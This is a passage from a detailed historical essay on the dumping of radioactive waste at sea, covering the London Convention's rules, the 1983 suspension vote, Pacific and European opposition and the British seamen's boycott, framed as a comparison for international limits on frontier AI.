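# The 1983 halt and 1993 ban on dumping radioactive waste at sea, and what they suggest for frontier AI

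## What was dumped at sea, by whom, and under what rules?

From 1946 to 1993, governments dumped some of their radioactive waste at sea. The London Convention, a treaty adopted in 1972 to control the dumping of all kinds of waste from ships and aircraft, came to govern the practice. At a meeting of the treaty's parties in February 1983, a majority of the states that voted, most of which had never dumped radioactive waste, chose to suspend the practice. Scientists then reviewed it and judged the risk very small, but the parties extended the suspension in 1985 and made it a binding ban in 1993.

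A small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time). Some governments with no such company at home would like limits on those that have one. States in roughly that position got the limits they wanted on dumping radioactive waste at sea. How well the comparison holds for AI depends on what the waste was, how few states were still dumping it by 1982, and how much power the treaty gave a majority over an unwilling minority.

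### The waste and its units

Radioactive waste contains unstable atoms that give off radiation as they decay. Its activity is the rate of decay, measured in becquerels (Bq), or decays per second. A becquerel is tiny, so figures in dumping records are in terabecquerels (TBq, a trillion becquerels) and petabecquerels (PBq, a thousand terabecquerels). Older documents use the curie (Ci), which is 37 billion becquerels, so a terabecquerel is about 27 curies.

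Neither unit measures harm. The sievert (Sv) comes closer, because it measures the radiation dose to a person, adjusted for the kind of radiation and the sensitivity of the organs it reaches. Most people get two or three thousandths of a sievert a year from natural sources. The same number of becquerels can produce very different doses, depending on which atoms are decaying and whether anyone comes near or swallows them. In 1980, for example, Switzerland dumped 1,904 TBq, nearly half as much as the United Kingdom did that year, but 1,876 TBq of it was tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen whose radiation cannot get through human skin. These figures come from the *Inventory of radioactive waste disposals at sea* (1999), a country-by-country record compiled from official returns by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy.

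High-level waste is the most intensely radioactive part of what the nuclear industry leaves behind. The IAEA wrote a provisional definition for the London Convention in 1974 and revised it in 1978 and 1986. The 1986 version covers used reactor fuel, and also the liquid from the first stage of reprocessing, in which a plant dissolves used fuel to recover plutonium and uranium. Beyond that it takes in anything above a certain activity per kilogram:

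- 50 million becquerels for alpha emitters, such as most forms of plutonium;
- 20 billion for beta and gamma emitters (other than tritium) that take more than a year to lose half their activity;
- 3 trillion for tritium, and for beta and gamma emitters that decay faster than that.

The alpha limit is by far the tightest. Alpha radiation hardly penetrates anything, but it does a lot of damage once the emitter is inside the body.

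Under the treaty, low-level waste meant anything below the limits, including much that nuclear engineers would call intermediate-level. It typically consisted of paper and cloth from cleaning up contamination, used filters and resins, protective clothing and old equipment. It came from power stations, hospitals, laboratories, factories and the dismantling of nuclear plants. Finn (1981), in *Ocean Disposal of Radioactive Wastes*, a legal study from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, noted that much waste from nuclear sites was barely more radioactive than its surroundings, and that regulators had not settled the level below which they would stop treating it as radioactive. Beta and gamma emitters accounted for more than 98% of the activity in the waste at the North Atlantic sites, and tritium alone for a third. The rest came from alpha emitters, almost entirely plutonium and americium.

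### Drums, ships and the deep sea

Operators usually set the waste in concrete or bitumen inside a metal drum. Belgium mostly used drums of 220 or 400 litres. Ships took the drums to a designated position in the open ocean, where crews dropped them overboard to sink. In 1982 Belgium alone dumped 6,307 containers, averaging about 800 kilograms each.

The drums were meant to contain the waste only temporarily. Under the guidelines that the European dumping states followed, a package had to survive the descent and would normally stay intact for some time afterwards. *Historic Dumping of Low-Level Radioactive Waste in the North-East Atlantic*, a report by OSPAR, the commission that administers the treaty on the North-East Atlantic, puts that time at a few years, long enough for the short-lived substances to decay. After that, slow leakage and dilution were part of the plan. In 1992, scientists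 found raised levels of plutonium-238 in water at the Atlantic sites, a sign that packages were leaking. The IAEA's *Inventory of Radioactive Material Resulting from Historical Dumping, Accidents and Losses* points out that the designers had expected this.

The case for dumping in the deep sea was that several kilometres of water would separate the drums from people, and whatever leaked would spread through an enormous volume. IAEA guidance from 1965 called for sites with an average depth of more than 4,000 metres, away from fishing grounds, spawning areas, shipping lanes and submarine cables. Cost was also a factor, especially for states with little room to bury waste on land. The sea was also already radioactive. The IAEA estimates that natural substances in the world's oceans amount to more than 10 billion TBq, while all the waste that states ever dumped came to about 85,000 TBq, less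 than one part in 100,000.

That ratio may be less reassuring than it looks, because a total for the whole ocean doesn't show how much reaches a particular fish or the person who eats it. Working that out required models of currents, sediments and food chains, which the later expert reviews relied on.

Early practice also fell well short of the theory. British ships dumped waste in the English Channel through the 1950s and into the 1960s, in 65 to 160 metres of water. American operators used a 92-metre-deep site in Massachusetts Bay, and New Zealand dropped a few drums and barrels in 18 metres of water just outside Lyttelton harbour. The Europeans settled on deep water later, and most of their dumping took place from the 1970s on, at depths of 3,000 to 5,000 metres. The last site they shared was about 550 kilometres off the European continental shelf, according to a 1992 article in the IAEA's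 bulletin.

### The record by country

According to OSPAR, European states dumped more than 150,000 tonnes of material in the North-East Atlantic between 1949 and 1982, with a total activity of 42.4 PBq. The table gives the IAEA's figures for each state. The European tonnages in it add up to only about 144,000, but the activities add up to within 0.1 PBq of OSPAR's total. The weights include the concrete and steel packaging, so the waste itself weighed much less.

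| State | Ocean | Years | Amount | Activity (TBq) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | North-East Atlantic | 1949–1982 | 74,052 tonnes | 35,088 |
| Switzerland | North-East Atlantic | 1969–1982 | 5,321 tonnes | 4,419 |
| Belgium | North-East Atlantic | 1960–1982 | 29,731 tonnes | 2,120 |
| France | North-East Atlantic | 1967 and 1969 | 14,199 tonnes | 353 |
| Netherlands | North-East Atlantic | 1967–1982 | 19,162 tonnes | 336 |
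| Sweden | North-East Atlantic | 1969 | 1,080 tonnes | 3 |
| West Germany | North-East Atlantic | 1967 | 181 tonnes | 0.2 |
| Italy | North-East Atlantic | 1969 | 45 tonnes | 0.2 |
| United States | Atlantic | 1949–1967 | 34,282 containers | 2,942 |
| United States | Pacific | 1946–1970 | 56,261 containers | 554 |
| Japan | Pacific | 1955–1969 | 3,031 drums | 15 |
| New Zealand | Pacific | 1954–1976 | 39 packages | 1 |
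| South Korea | Pacific | 1968–1972 | 45 tonnes | unknown |

The United Kingdom accounts for about half the European total by weight and 83% by activity. Nearly all the rest of the world total of 85 PBq was waste that the Soviet Union dumped without telling the other parties. The Western record is also incomplete. In 1997 and 1998 the British government reported further dumping in coastal waters, after officials found records of it in the public archives. One entry concerns 35,000 faulty luminous dials that may or may not have been dumped at sea.

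By 1982 only four of these states were still dumping: Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. That year they dumped about 11,700 tonnes between them, more than in any earlier year at the Atlantic sites, according to the IAEA's figures. Belgium dumped the most by weight, 5,100 tonnes, but the United Kingdom's 2,697 tonnes contained 80% of the activity. The activity of European dumping had also risen, from 7,850 curies in 1967 to 84,500 in 1979 by Finn's figures, and it peaked in 1980 at almost 7 PBq (close to 190,000 curies).

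The United States had stopped dumping in 1970. Its Atomic Energy Commission had issued no permits to new firms since 1960, and burial in shallow trenches on land had become cheaper. Finn reports that the halt is usually explained by this lower cost, worry about dumping, and a stricter policy at the commission. But a 1972 law allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to license dumping, and in 1981 the agency was considering new rules under which it could resume. The US Navy was also thinking about sinking the reactors of old submarines.

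Japan had stopped dumping radioactive waste at sea in 1969, but in 1980 its government announced that it would resume, starting with 5,000 to 10,000 drums of low-level waste at a site 6,000 metres deep and 900 kilometres south-east of Tokyo. The site was about as close to the Northern Mariana Islands as it was to Tokyo. Soon afterwards, Japan's Science and Technology Agency revealed that the earlier dumping had taken place only 40 kilometres from the entrance to Tokyo Bay.

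If practising states include those with firm plans to dump, the other parties knew of five in 1982: the four European states and Japan.

### Lists, permits and supervisors

The London Convention came into force on 30 August 1975. Its parties hold Consultative Meetings at least once every two years, and the International Maritime Organization in London acts as their secretariat. Article IV of the treaty, the United Nations' *Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution by Dumping of Wastes* (1972), sorts all waste into three groups. Parties had to prohibit the dumping of anything listed in Annex I, which officials called the black list. They could allow the dumping of anything in Annex II, the grey list, only under a special permit, which had to be granted in advance for each application. Everything else needed a general permit.

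The *Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution by Dumping of Wastes* (1972) put high-level radioactive waste on its black list, next to mercury, crude oil and materials for chemical warfare. It left "the competent international body in this field", the IAEA, to define which radioactive waste was unsuitable for dumping. All other radioactive waste was on the grey list, and the IAEA was to recommend how states should issue the special permits for dumping it. *Sea disposal of radioactive wastes* (Sjoblom and Linsley, 1994) describes these recommendations, which covered site selection, environmental assessment and record-keeping, and included a request that states notify the secretariat before dumping. States were supposed to take this advice fully into account.

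Each party named its own authority to issue permits for waste loaded onto ships in its territory, and no other party had to agree. Dumping was lawful as long as the authority kept and reported records of what was dumped and where, and considered the factors in Annex III. These included how toxic and long-lived the waste was, how it might affect fisheries, and whether a practical alternative existed on land.

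A second body, the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), supervised European dumping. It is part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich industrial states. From 1967 the NEA organised joint dumping operations for its members. It designated the site, arranged and oversaw the transport and dumping, and saw to the financial security. In July 1977 the OECD's governing council set up the Multilateral Consultation and Surveillance Mechanism, which formally committed members that dumped to follow the NEA's guidelines and submit their operations to consultation and surveillance. Sjoblom and Linsley write that dumping was solely a national matter until 1977, but that fits the legal position better than the practical one, since the NEA had been running the joint operations for ten years. A research programme to monitor the Atlantic site followed at the start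 of the 1980s.

This was a lot of oversight by the standards of the time. Finn observed that radioactive waste dumping was the only kind that states organised jointly, and the only kind for which international agreements required prior notification and consultation. But the NEA's mechanism was an arrangement among OECD members, so a Pacific island government worried about drums of Japanese waste was not represented in it, though it could vote in the London Convention if it was a party.

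### Changing the lists

The obvious way to end the dumping of low-level waste for good was to move all radioactive waste from Annex II to Annex I. Article XV sets out the procedure for this, which differs from the one for amending the body of the treaty. An amendment to the body needs a two-thirds majority of the parties present at a meeting. It then takes effect only after two thirds of all parties have formally accepted it, which can take years, and it binds only the parties that accept it.

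Amendments to the annexes also need a two-thirds majority of those present, but they take effect 100 days after the vote for every party except those that have declared by then that they "are not able to accept the amendment at that time". A party that has opted out can accept the amendment later.

The parties had already used the procedure in October 1978, when they amended the annexes to cover the burning of waste at sea and agreed to count the 100 days from 1 December. The new rules took effect on 11 March 1979 for all parties except West Germany and New Zealand, according to the United Nations' *Amendments to the annexes to the above-mentioned Convention, concerning incineration at sea* (1978).

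The only condition Article XV sets on the content of amendments to the annexes is that they "will be based on scientific or technical considerations". The United Nations' *Amendments to annexes I and II to the above-mentioned Convention* (1980) records that the parties repeated this condition when they next amended the annexes, in 1980, with "shall" in place of "will". This test is loose, because the drafters did not specify how strong the scientific considerations had to be, whether doubt about safety was one of them, or who would decide whether an amendment met the condition. Still, the states that dumped waste could use it to ask for scientific evidence from anyone who proposed to ban the dumping of low-level waste.

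A state that practised dumping could also opt out. However large the margin by which it lost the vote, it could send in its declaration within the 100 days and keep issuing permits under the old lists without breaking the treaty. Otherwise, it could leave the Convention on six months' notice.

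## Who moved to stop the dumping in 1983, and how did they win the vote?

When the treaty's parties met in London from 14 to 18 February 1983, the states that wanted to end radioactive dumping did not have the votes to amend the annexes. Kiribati and Nauru, two small Pacific states, proposed a ban anyway. Five Nordic states wanted a ban starting in 1990, and Spain wanted dumping to stop while scientists studied it. The opponents of dumping won by putting the ban aside for two years and passing a version of Spain's text, a non-binding resolution that needed only a simple majority.

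### The Pacific islands

Pacific islanders had reason to distrust official assurances about radioactivity well before Japan announced its plan. *The Waste Bin* (Branch, 1984) recounts the region's history with nuclear weapons. The aircraft that bombed Hiroshima took off from Tinian, in the Northern Mariana Islands. The United States then tested bombs at Bikini and Enewetak, two atolls in the Marshall Islands. Within four months, ocean currents had carried contamination 1,200 miles west to Guam, where radioactivity in the marine food chain rose to 100 times its usual level. The authorities eventually declared Bikini safe and its people went home, but they left again when tests found high levels of radioactive substances in their bodies.

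Kiribati and Nauru also depended on fish, which was one of their two staple foods and an important part of their economies, according to *Radwaste Disposal and the Global Ocean Dumping Convention* (Ringius, 1992). This doctoral thesis draws on the meeting records and interviews with delegates.

Japan's first shipments would have been small. Branch puts the activity of the first 10,000 drums at 500 curies. But if the trial went well, Japan meant to dump up to 100,000 curies a year at the same site. That is close to the 109,000 or so curies that the largest dumper put into the Atlantic in 1982, according to a minister's figures in *nuclear waste dumping at sea*, from Hansard, the official record of the British Parliament. The Japanese government cited the London Convention as its legal authority and planned to start once it had ratified the treaty.

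In 1980, elected leaders from Guam, Saipan, Samoa, Nauru and the American-run Trust Territory met on Guam and invited officials from Japan's Science and Technology Agency to explain Japan's dumping plan. The speaker of Palau's legislature compared it to throwing "the seeds of a poisonous fruit" into a neighbour's yard. Branch, who sympathises with the islanders, concedes that their arguments were emotional and at first had no scientific evidence behind them. Even so, the arguments led the officials to say publicly that Japan would not dump until it had the understanding of the Pacific peoples, and a team of Japanese scientists toured the region to seek it.

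They didn't get it. The lieutenant governor of Guam and the governor of the Northern Marianas took a petition from seventy organisations to the Japanese parliament. The agency's director, Ichiro Nakagawa, told them that a person could safely sleep in the same bed as one of the drums. Japan and the United States were also studying Palmyra and other Pacific islands as places to store 10,000 tons of used reactor fuel. That plan was for high-level waste on land and had nothing to do with the drums, but Ringius finds that it added momentum to the protests because it fitted a widespread belief that the larger powers treated the region as a dumping ground.

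The islanders objected partly because they thought the dumping was unfair. Branch writes that they had received no benefit from nuclear power and Japan was now asking them to accept its garbage. Showing that the risk was small would not have resolved that objection, and Branch reports a general feeling among islanders that they needed no more scientific evidence to act.

The government of the Northern Marianas hired W. Jackson Davis, a University of California biologist who had studied the old American dump sites off California, to review Japan's safety assessment. In May 1981 it released his review, which listed what he considered seven major errors. The most important was the assumption in Japan's models that leaked waste would spread evenly through the ocean. Surveys of the American sites had found it concentrated near the drums, where fish could take it up. Japan announced a further delay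 after Davis met its officials that September.

### Joining the treaty

The planned dumping had been delayed but not cancelled. Several of the governments that had protested loudest could not change the treaty, because only states could join it and Guam, American Samoa and the Northern Marianas were under American rule. Kiribati and Nauru were independent, so they could join.

The idea of Pacific countries joining the London Convention to stop the dumping seems to have had more than one source. The Committee to Bridge the Gap, an American campaign group, recalls in *outlawing ocean dumping of nuclear waste* that officials of a Pacific island nation sent it a telegram asking for help. Davis, a colleague of the group, went to the islands, and when he returned they planned for Kiribati and Nauru to join the convention, because a member could propose a ban. Governments in the region had a similar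 idea. In March 1982 a conference on the environment at Rarotonga, in the Cook Islands, asked every eligible Pacific country to join. According to Branch, the conference adopted two strategies, which were to change the London Convention from inside, with the help of sympathetic members elsewhere, and to write a regional treaty that would take precedence over it.

Kiribati acted first, depositing its papers with the British government on 12 May 1982, two months after the conference, according to the United Nations treaty record. It joined by succession, in which a new state takes over treaty commitments that its former ruler made on its behalf. The succession took effect retroactively from 12 July 1979, the day Kiribati became independent of Britain. Kiribati, which would propose the ban, thus inherited its seat from Britain, the state that dumped the most. Ringius dates Kiribati's membership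 from 11 June 1982 and Nauru's from 25 August. Papua New Guinea, New Zealand and the Philippines already belonged. Fiji at first stayed out, arguing that a treaty Japan could cite in its own defence was too lenient to be worth joining.

By 23 September, less than a month after Nauru became a member, the two states had submitted a scientific paper to the secretariat.

### Greenpeace and the Atlantic site

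Opposition in Europe started earlier, in July 1978, when the environmental group Greenpeace sent its ship, the *Rainbow Warrior*, to meet the freighter *Gem*. The UK Atomic Energy Authority chartered the *Gem* every year to dump drums of radioactive waste some 400 miles south-west of Cornwall. The campaigners steered rubber dinghies under the platforms from which the crew tipped the drums, and a drum smashed one of the dinghies. Parmentier, who had worked on the campaign from the beginning, writes in *Greenpeace and the Dumping of Wastes at Sea* (1999) that almost nobody noticed.

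Greenpeace protesters went back each summer. Crews turned fire hoses on the dinghies to flood the engines, so Greenpeace found pilots who could dodge the hoses. When the dumpers built cages around the platforms, the protesters climbed the cages to get on board. In August 1982 a group boarded the *Gem* and several chained themselves to it, although the High Court in London had ordered Greenpeace to keep away, as The Press' *N-waste ship stormed* (1982) reported. Later that month two drums hit a dinghy carrying protesters, and a Dutch ship stopped dumping for a day.

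The dinghy incident made good television, and Ringius credits it with turning a routine operation into an international scandal. The European Parliament passed a resolution urging the European Commission to use any procedure it had to stop the dumping. Within a month of the incident, the Dutch government suspended its own dumping. A ministry spokesman said the ministry still thought the method was safe but that Dutch society did not want it. In Belgium, the mayor of Bruges tried to keep a shipment out of the city's territory, but the national government overruled the attempt.

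Greenpeace also worked much less visibly, through the London Convention. Whenever it protested, governments replied that the convention authorised what they were doing, and Parmentier says this is why Greenpeace took an interest in the treaty. In 1981 it applied for observer status, which allowed it to speak at Consultative Meetings and submit papers, but not to vote. It used that position to work with small delegations, which had few people to cover a long technical agenda. Even Ireland, which was not among the smallest parties, sent only four officials in 1983, from three departments. In later years Greenpeace circulated its own annotated agenda to every party before each key meeting.

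Greenpeace's share of the credit is hard to determine. Parmentier thinks the restrictions on dumping would not exist without Greenpeace. The Committee to Bridge the Gap gives much of the credit to Davis and describes Greenpeace's work as substantial. Both accounts come from participants describing their own success. The record fits a division of labour in which Greenpeace did most to make dumping unpopular in Europe, while Davis and his American colleagues helped two Pacific governments bring a formal proposal to the meeting.

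Greenpeace also had aims beyond keeping the seas clean. Ringius quotes a campaign newsletter arguing that a ban would hasten the end of the nuclear industry, especially in Britain. The industry suspected that the campaign was partly an attempt to stop the United States and Japan before they began.

### Spain and Ireland

The Atlantic site lay about 700 kilometres off Galicia, in north-western Spain, where many coastal towns depended on fishing. In the summer of 1982, thousands of people with placards met the Greenpeace crew in the port of Vigo, and two trawlers carrying local politicians escorted the protest ship to the site. The politicians appealed to the captain of a dumping ship by loudspeaker. In early September, an estimated 25,000 people demonstrated in Galicia, according to The Press' *N-waste dumping protest suspended* (1982).

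Until then the national government had done little. Asked about Atlantic dumping in October 1981 in the Congreso de los Diputados, the lower house of the Spanish parliament, it said that it had not needed to protest since ratifying the London Convention, but would use the treaty's legal mechanisms if Spain's interests required it. The Socialists under Felipe González took office in late 1982, intending to end the dumping off the Spanish coast. At the London meeting a few months later, the Spanish delegation told the other parties that it was acting because dumping caused great public concern at home and scientists disagreed about its long-term effects.

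Ireland was in a similar position, since the site was 370 miles off its south-west coast, according to one member of its parliament. Its delegates said that they opposed dumping in principle and that governments wishing to dump had to show that it was safe. However, during questions in the lower house on 3 March, the responsible minister admitted that some Irish businesses bought radioactive materials from Britain and returned them after use, and that the British then presumably dumped them (Dáil Éireann, *London Dumping Convention*, 1983).

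### The Nordic states

Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden had less at stake than Galicia or Kiribati. They had national bans on dumping and preferred to put radioactive waste in repositories on land, which Finland and Sweden were developing by 1985. Sweden had dumped a little waste in 1969 and never did so again. A global ban would require little change from these countries, and it would hold their neighbours to a rule they already followed.

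The five countries disagreed on how fast to go. The marine division of Denmark's environmental agency, which wrote the country's policy, wanted the group to support the immediate ban that Kiribati and Nauru were proposing, but the other four refused. Ringius also found that the agency had not consulted Denmark's own radiation scientists, so its position did not come from scientific advice. Those scientists, like most of their colleagues abroad, thought the risk from low-level waste was very low. Two of the Danish officials later went to work for Greenpeace.

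### Four texts on the table

The parties had four competing drafts to deal with in February.

Kiribati and Nauru proposed amending Annexes I and II to ban the dumping of any radioactive waste at sea. The ban would apply at once to every state that accepted it. This was the only draft that would have legally prohibited dumping immediately, and Article XV required it to have a two-thirds majority and a scientific basis.

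The Nordic draft was an amendment to that amendment. It kept the ban but moved the start to 1 January 1990, to give the dumping states time to build something on land. It set eight conditions for the years in between. Ringius describes four of them:

- states would control dumping more strictly;
- the amount dumped would not rise above its existing level;
- ships would use only existing sites;
- no new state would start.

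The last two would have stopped Japan's plan on their own, and would also have prevented the United States from opening new sites for its old submarines. The Nordic compromise therefore offered the Pacific islands most of what they needed, but it would have allowed up to seven more summers of dumping off Galicia.

Spain's draft was a resolution and left the annexes alone. It called for states to suspend dumping until researchers had established all its effects.

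In January, according to Hansard (1983), a minister told Parliament that the British delegation had instructions to oppose the amendment from Kiribati and Nauru. The minister said that any amendment had to rest on sound scientific or technical considerations, and that the two islands had not made such a case. Britain submitted its own draft resolution, and the Philippines proposed changes to it.

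### The islands' scientific paper

Because Article XV called for a scientific basis, much of the argument was about a paper that Kiribati and Nauru had submitted, which the secretariat circulated as document LDC 7/INF.2. Davis wrote it with four co-authors, including Jon Van Dyke, a law professor in Hawaii, and Daniel Hirsch of the Committee to Bridge the Gap. *Evaluation of oceanic radioactive dumping programs* (Davis, Van Dyke and colleagues, 1982) sets out the case in eight parts, some scientific and some legal.

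The paper cited evidence that old dump sites were leaking and that radioactivity from them had entered the food chain, including fish that people eat. It argued that the safety estimates for existing and planned dumping relied on incorrect models, models without adequate data, and untested safety factors. The international estimates of cancer risk from radiation dated from the 1950s, it said, and newer evidence suggested that the risk was higher. It added that no one had collected enough data at the sites to assess the effects, or compiled a full register of what was on the seabed. A mistake at sea was also irreversible, whereas operators could retrieve waste stored on land. Finally, the paper described the legal status of dumping in international waters as unclear, and argued that a minority of people had no right to damage something that belonged to everyone.

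Leakage alone proved little, because the designers of the drums had always expected them to leak. The important question was how large a dose reached people, and the paper's summary gives no estimate of that. The criticisms of the models and the monitoring were stronger, since a state that claims a practice is safe should be able to show how it knows. But doubts about a safety estimate do not show that dumping was dangerous.

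The Irish minister, whose government wanted dumping to end, largely agreed. After reading the evidence, the minister told Dáil Éireann that it proved waste could escape but was "rather weak" on how real the danger was.

Charles Hollister, a geologist at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, was harsher. He said that Davis and his co-authors had misinterpreted his research on deep-sea currents, that their paper was not the balanced evaluation they claimed, and that the parties should not consider any amendment until somebody had produced such an evaluation. Hollister was a prominent advocate of burying high-level waste under the seabed, so he had a stake in the argument too, though he could still be right about his own research. France circulated his comments to the parties in December 1983, ten months after the vote.

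Scientists working for the Pacific governments did not support the paper either. The South Pacific Commission, a regional intergovernmental body, asked a technical group to review radioactivity in the region. Branch reports that the group found Japan's planned dumping to be well within international limits and not a significant safety concern. The group added that scientists understood ocean processes too poorly to make exact predictions.

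At the February meeting, the British delegation said that the islands' documents did not provide the basis Article XV required, and that those who wanted to change the treaty had to prove dumping unsafe. Switzerland agreed entirely. The United States wanted sound evidence of harm to health or the marine environment before it would consider a ban, and Japan said the existing rules already had a firm scientific basis.

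Kiribati and Nauru replied that they lacked scientific resources. This was hard to dispute, because Nauru's representative at the meeting was Davis himself, an American professor. The reply also exposed a problem with the British position. If objectors must prove harm, and the states with the laboratories, ships and data are mostly those that dump or want to, a country such as Nauru can hardly ever succeed, even if it is right. But an opponent can always ask for one more study if the dumping states have to prove safety. Ringius reads the treaty as favouring Britain on this point, but says that Britain failed to persuade the meeting.

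### From amendment to resolution

The parties debated the texts at length and then negotiated informally. It became clear that the amendment would fail. It needed a two-thirds majority, and Branch says the members were about equally divided on a total ban.

What followed took four steps.

First, the parties agreed to set the amendment aside and have a group of experts review its scientific basis and report in time for a 1985 meeting. Both sides had reason to accept this. Britain, the United States and Hollister had said that the evidence was inadequate, so they could hardly object to collecting more. For Kiribati and Nauru, it was better than losing a vote, because the proposal remained under consideration and others would do the scientific work that the two countries could not afford.

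Second, the Nordic states withdrew their draft, which was an amendment to the islands' proposal and had nothing to amend while that proposal was on hold.

Third, Spain came back with a revised resolution. Since the parties had just referred the amendment to experts, the new text called for all dumping of radioactive material at sea to stop until the experts delivered their final report. The dumping states had insisted that science come first, and Spain was now asking them to wait for it. A delegation could vote for the resolution without accepting that dumping was dangerous or that Davis was right. The resolution also needed only a simple majority.

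Fourth, the opponents tried to prevent a vote. Japan, Canada and the United States submitted proposals meant to produce a consensus, but the chairman ruled them too late. A consensus text would have needed the agreement of the dumping states, which could have held out for something weaker, whereas in a vote every country counted equally, including Britain and Nauru.

Two weeks later, the Irish minister told Dáil Éireann why Ireland had backed the Nordic draft but then voted for Spain's. Under a two-thirds rule, the minister said, a state sometimes has to support "something which is less than ideal" to get enough votes. A deputy replied that he would never agree to this tactic. The minister had the rules slightly wrong, since the two-thirds requirement applied to the amendment and not to the resolution Ireland had voted for. The coalition had given up the legal force of an amendment for a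 resolution that could win a majority.

### The roll call

The parties adopted the resolution, LDC.14(7), by 19 votes to 6, with 5 abstentions. The table groups the voters by what they had dumped, or planned to dump, according to the IAEA's inventory and the histories by Ringius and Parmentier.

| Vote | States | Radioactive dumping at sea |
| --- | --- | --- |
| For | Argentina, Canada, Chile, Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Ireland, Kiribati, Mexico, Morocco, Nauru, Nigeria, Norway, Papua New Guinea, Philippines, Portugal, Spain | None on record |
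| For | Sweden | Dumped in 1969 |
| For | New Zealand | Dumped small amounts, 1954–1976 |
| Against | Netherlands, Switzerland, United Kingdom | Dumped in 1982 |
| Against | Japan | Dumped until 1969; planned to resume |
| Against | United States | Dumped until 1970; was considering resuming |
| Against | South Africa | None on record, but Ringius counts it among states considering or involved in dumping |
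| Abstained | France, West Germany | Dumped in the 1960s; hoped to resume, according to Parmentier |
| Abstained | Soviet Union | Dumped in secret |
| Abstained | Brazil, Greece | None on record |

Belgium, though still dumping in 1982, does not appear in the roll call.

Of the 19 states that voted in favour, 17 had no record of dumping, and the other two, Sweden and New Zealand, had dumped very little. No state that was still dumping, or had firm plans to, voted in favour. Sjoblom and Linsley write that the pressure for tighter limits came especially from smaller countries that did not use the sea for disposal. They are right that these countries were not using the sea for disposal, but "smaller" fits less well, given that Canada, Spain, Argentina, Mexico and Nigeria were all on the winning side.

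Argentina, Canada, Finland, Spain and Sweden voted for the resolution even though they ran nuclear power stations and had low-level waste of their own to dispose of. Like Nauru, they did not dump waste at sea, so the resolution did not require them to change anything. The same was true of the developing countries, which cast about half of the votes in favour. A Spanish delegate told Ringius that the sponsors had persuaded these countries easily, and Ringius points out that the few that produced radioactive waste were not dumping it at sea.

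Branch puts the majority at 75 percent, which leaves out the abstentions. The treaty also had 52 parties at the start of 1983, and only 32 sent delegations, by the Irish minister's count. Two of those 32 are missing from the roll call. An amendment would have needed two thirds of the parties present, or 22 votes if all 32 delegations were in the room. Even if every supporter of the pause had also supported a permanent ban, which is unlikely, the amendment would have fallen three votes short.

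Abstentions would have helped defeat the ban under the two-thirds rule, but they did not hurt Spain's side under a simple majority of votes cast. By abstaining, France and West Germany could avoid siding with the dumping states while keeping the option to dump waste themselves. French officials planned to join the 1984 dumping operation.

The American vote puzzled other delegations, because Congress had passed a two-year moratorium on dumping low-level waste only two months earlier. The American delegation said that decisions about dumping should rest on scientific and technical evidence. Many of those present doubted that this was the whole reason, since the United States had also tried to stop the resolution from coming to a vote. Ringius suggests two other reasons, that the Reagan administration had not wanted the moratorium and that the Navy still hoped to sink its retired submarines.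 But American marine scientists also generally opposed an unqualified ban and thought the public misjudged the risk, so the official explanation may have been sincere even if these other motives played a part.

Britain's explanation had a legal flaw. According to Hansard on nuclear waste dumping, a minister told Parliament that the resolution called on states to act before they had authoritative scientific advice, which would be contrary to Article XV. But the scientific test in that article applies to amendments to the annexes, and Spain's resolution did not amend them. The government made this point itself in April. Asked about its policy on the two-year moratorium, the same minister replied, according to Hansard, that no moratorium was in force because a call for voluntary suspension did not alter the Convention or its annexes.

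## Why did the ships stop when the resolution was not binding?

In April 1983 the British government told Parliament that no moratorium was in force (Hansard, 1983), and it was legally correct. The resolution was only a request to suspend dumping, so a government could refuse without breaching the treaty.

Britain could have continued dumping even under an amendment, which would have bound every party that did not opt out. But it would have had to declare formally that it rejected a rule the others had accepted, whereas it could ignore the resolution without declaring anything.

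Ringius reports that several delegations thought the resolution was morally binding, but Britain and Switzerland said at once that they did not feel bound. Britain still planned to dump 3,500 tonnes of waste in the summer of 1983, containing more than 150,000 curies. Figures in Hansard show that this was about 40% more radioactivity than it had dumped the year before.

In July the operation still had a licence. An MP asked the government to reconsider the plan to start on 11 July, and on 18 July a minister replied that there was no scientific justification for withdrawing the licence (Hansard, 1983). The minister also said that the resolution went against the spirit of Article XV, a weaker complaint than the government's earlier one that it was contrary to the article itself. Ten days later, another minister confirmed that sea disposal was still government policy and that the resolution had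 no legal force, but added that there was a national interest in overcoming certain "difficulties" (Hansard, 1983). The ship had still not sailed, more than two weeks after the planned starting date.

### The seamen's boycott

The difficulties were with the trade unions. Five summers of protest at sea had not prevented British dumping, so after the London vote Greenpeace approached the National Union of Seamen. In March 1983 the union passed a resolution in favour of ending the dumping. Its members were mainly worried about their safety when they handled the waste. In April, at a meeting Greenpeace organised, the Transport and General Workers' Union, the train drivers' union ASLEF and the National Union of Railwaymen also agreed to try to stop it. Together, the four unions represented many of the people who would have to move the drums to the port and out to sea.

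In June the seamen announced that they would not handle the waste, and they refused to crew the ship that Britain, Belgium and Switzerland had chartered for the summer. The ship had been fitted with a hole in the hull so that the crew could drop drums where Greenpeace could not reach them. This might have defeated Greenpeace's dinghies, but the ship could not sail without a crew. The transport workers' and train drivers' unions also told their members not to touch the drums. Ringius takes these events from reports at the time in *The Guardian*, *The Times* and *New Scientist*.

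The unions thought the government might use the armed forces instead. A transport union official said a fleet of protest boats was preparing to leave Spain for the dump site and that the union hoped to join it. Protesters in Galicia burned more than 150 British flags that July.

Ministers were looking for a way round the boycott. On 2 August the environment secretary, Jenkin, wrote to the agriculture minister, Michael Jopling (*Sea disposal of low-level radioactive waste*, 1983). The archive's catalogue summarises the letter as a "strategy for tackling trade union blockage". But at the end of August the British government announced that it had given up the operation, and the Belgian and Swiss governments gave up theirs at the same time.

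In September the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation to which most British unions belonged, condemned the dumping of nuclear waste at sea, called for faster work on land disposal and urged the government to comply with the February resolution. Unions voted on behalf of their members, and the count was 7,150,000 to 2,764,000. The vote came too late to have caused the cancellation, but the government now had a dispute with the whole union movement, which made an operation in 1984 much less likely.

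### From a boycott to a government policy

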